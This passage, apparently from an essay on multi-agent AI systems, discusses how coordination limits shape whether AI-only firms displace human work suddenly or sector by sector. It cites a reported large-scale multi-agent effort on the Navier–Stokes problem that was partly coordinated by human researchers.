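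Coordination can also improve without better agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) limited which agents could interact and found that this reduced the overhead of adding more. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures recorded in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems into several distinct organisational problems, similar to those in human organisations. A firm may solve one of these problems and still fail because of another, and a single score would not show this.

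In the model, a small improvement in coordination can make AI-only firms cheaper everywhere, so displacement could be sudden and widespread. If coordination instead consists of several abilities that matter differently for each kind of work, AI-only firms would more plausibly take over one line of business at a time, though each takeover might still be sudden for the people who work in it.

Very large teams of agents can already do valuable work despite diminishing returns. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with groups of agents that could message each other. The group that found the proof had about ten thousand agents working at once. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the group's size contributed.

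People also did some of the coordinating. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received, moved agents between problems, and used Codex to pass insights from one group to another.
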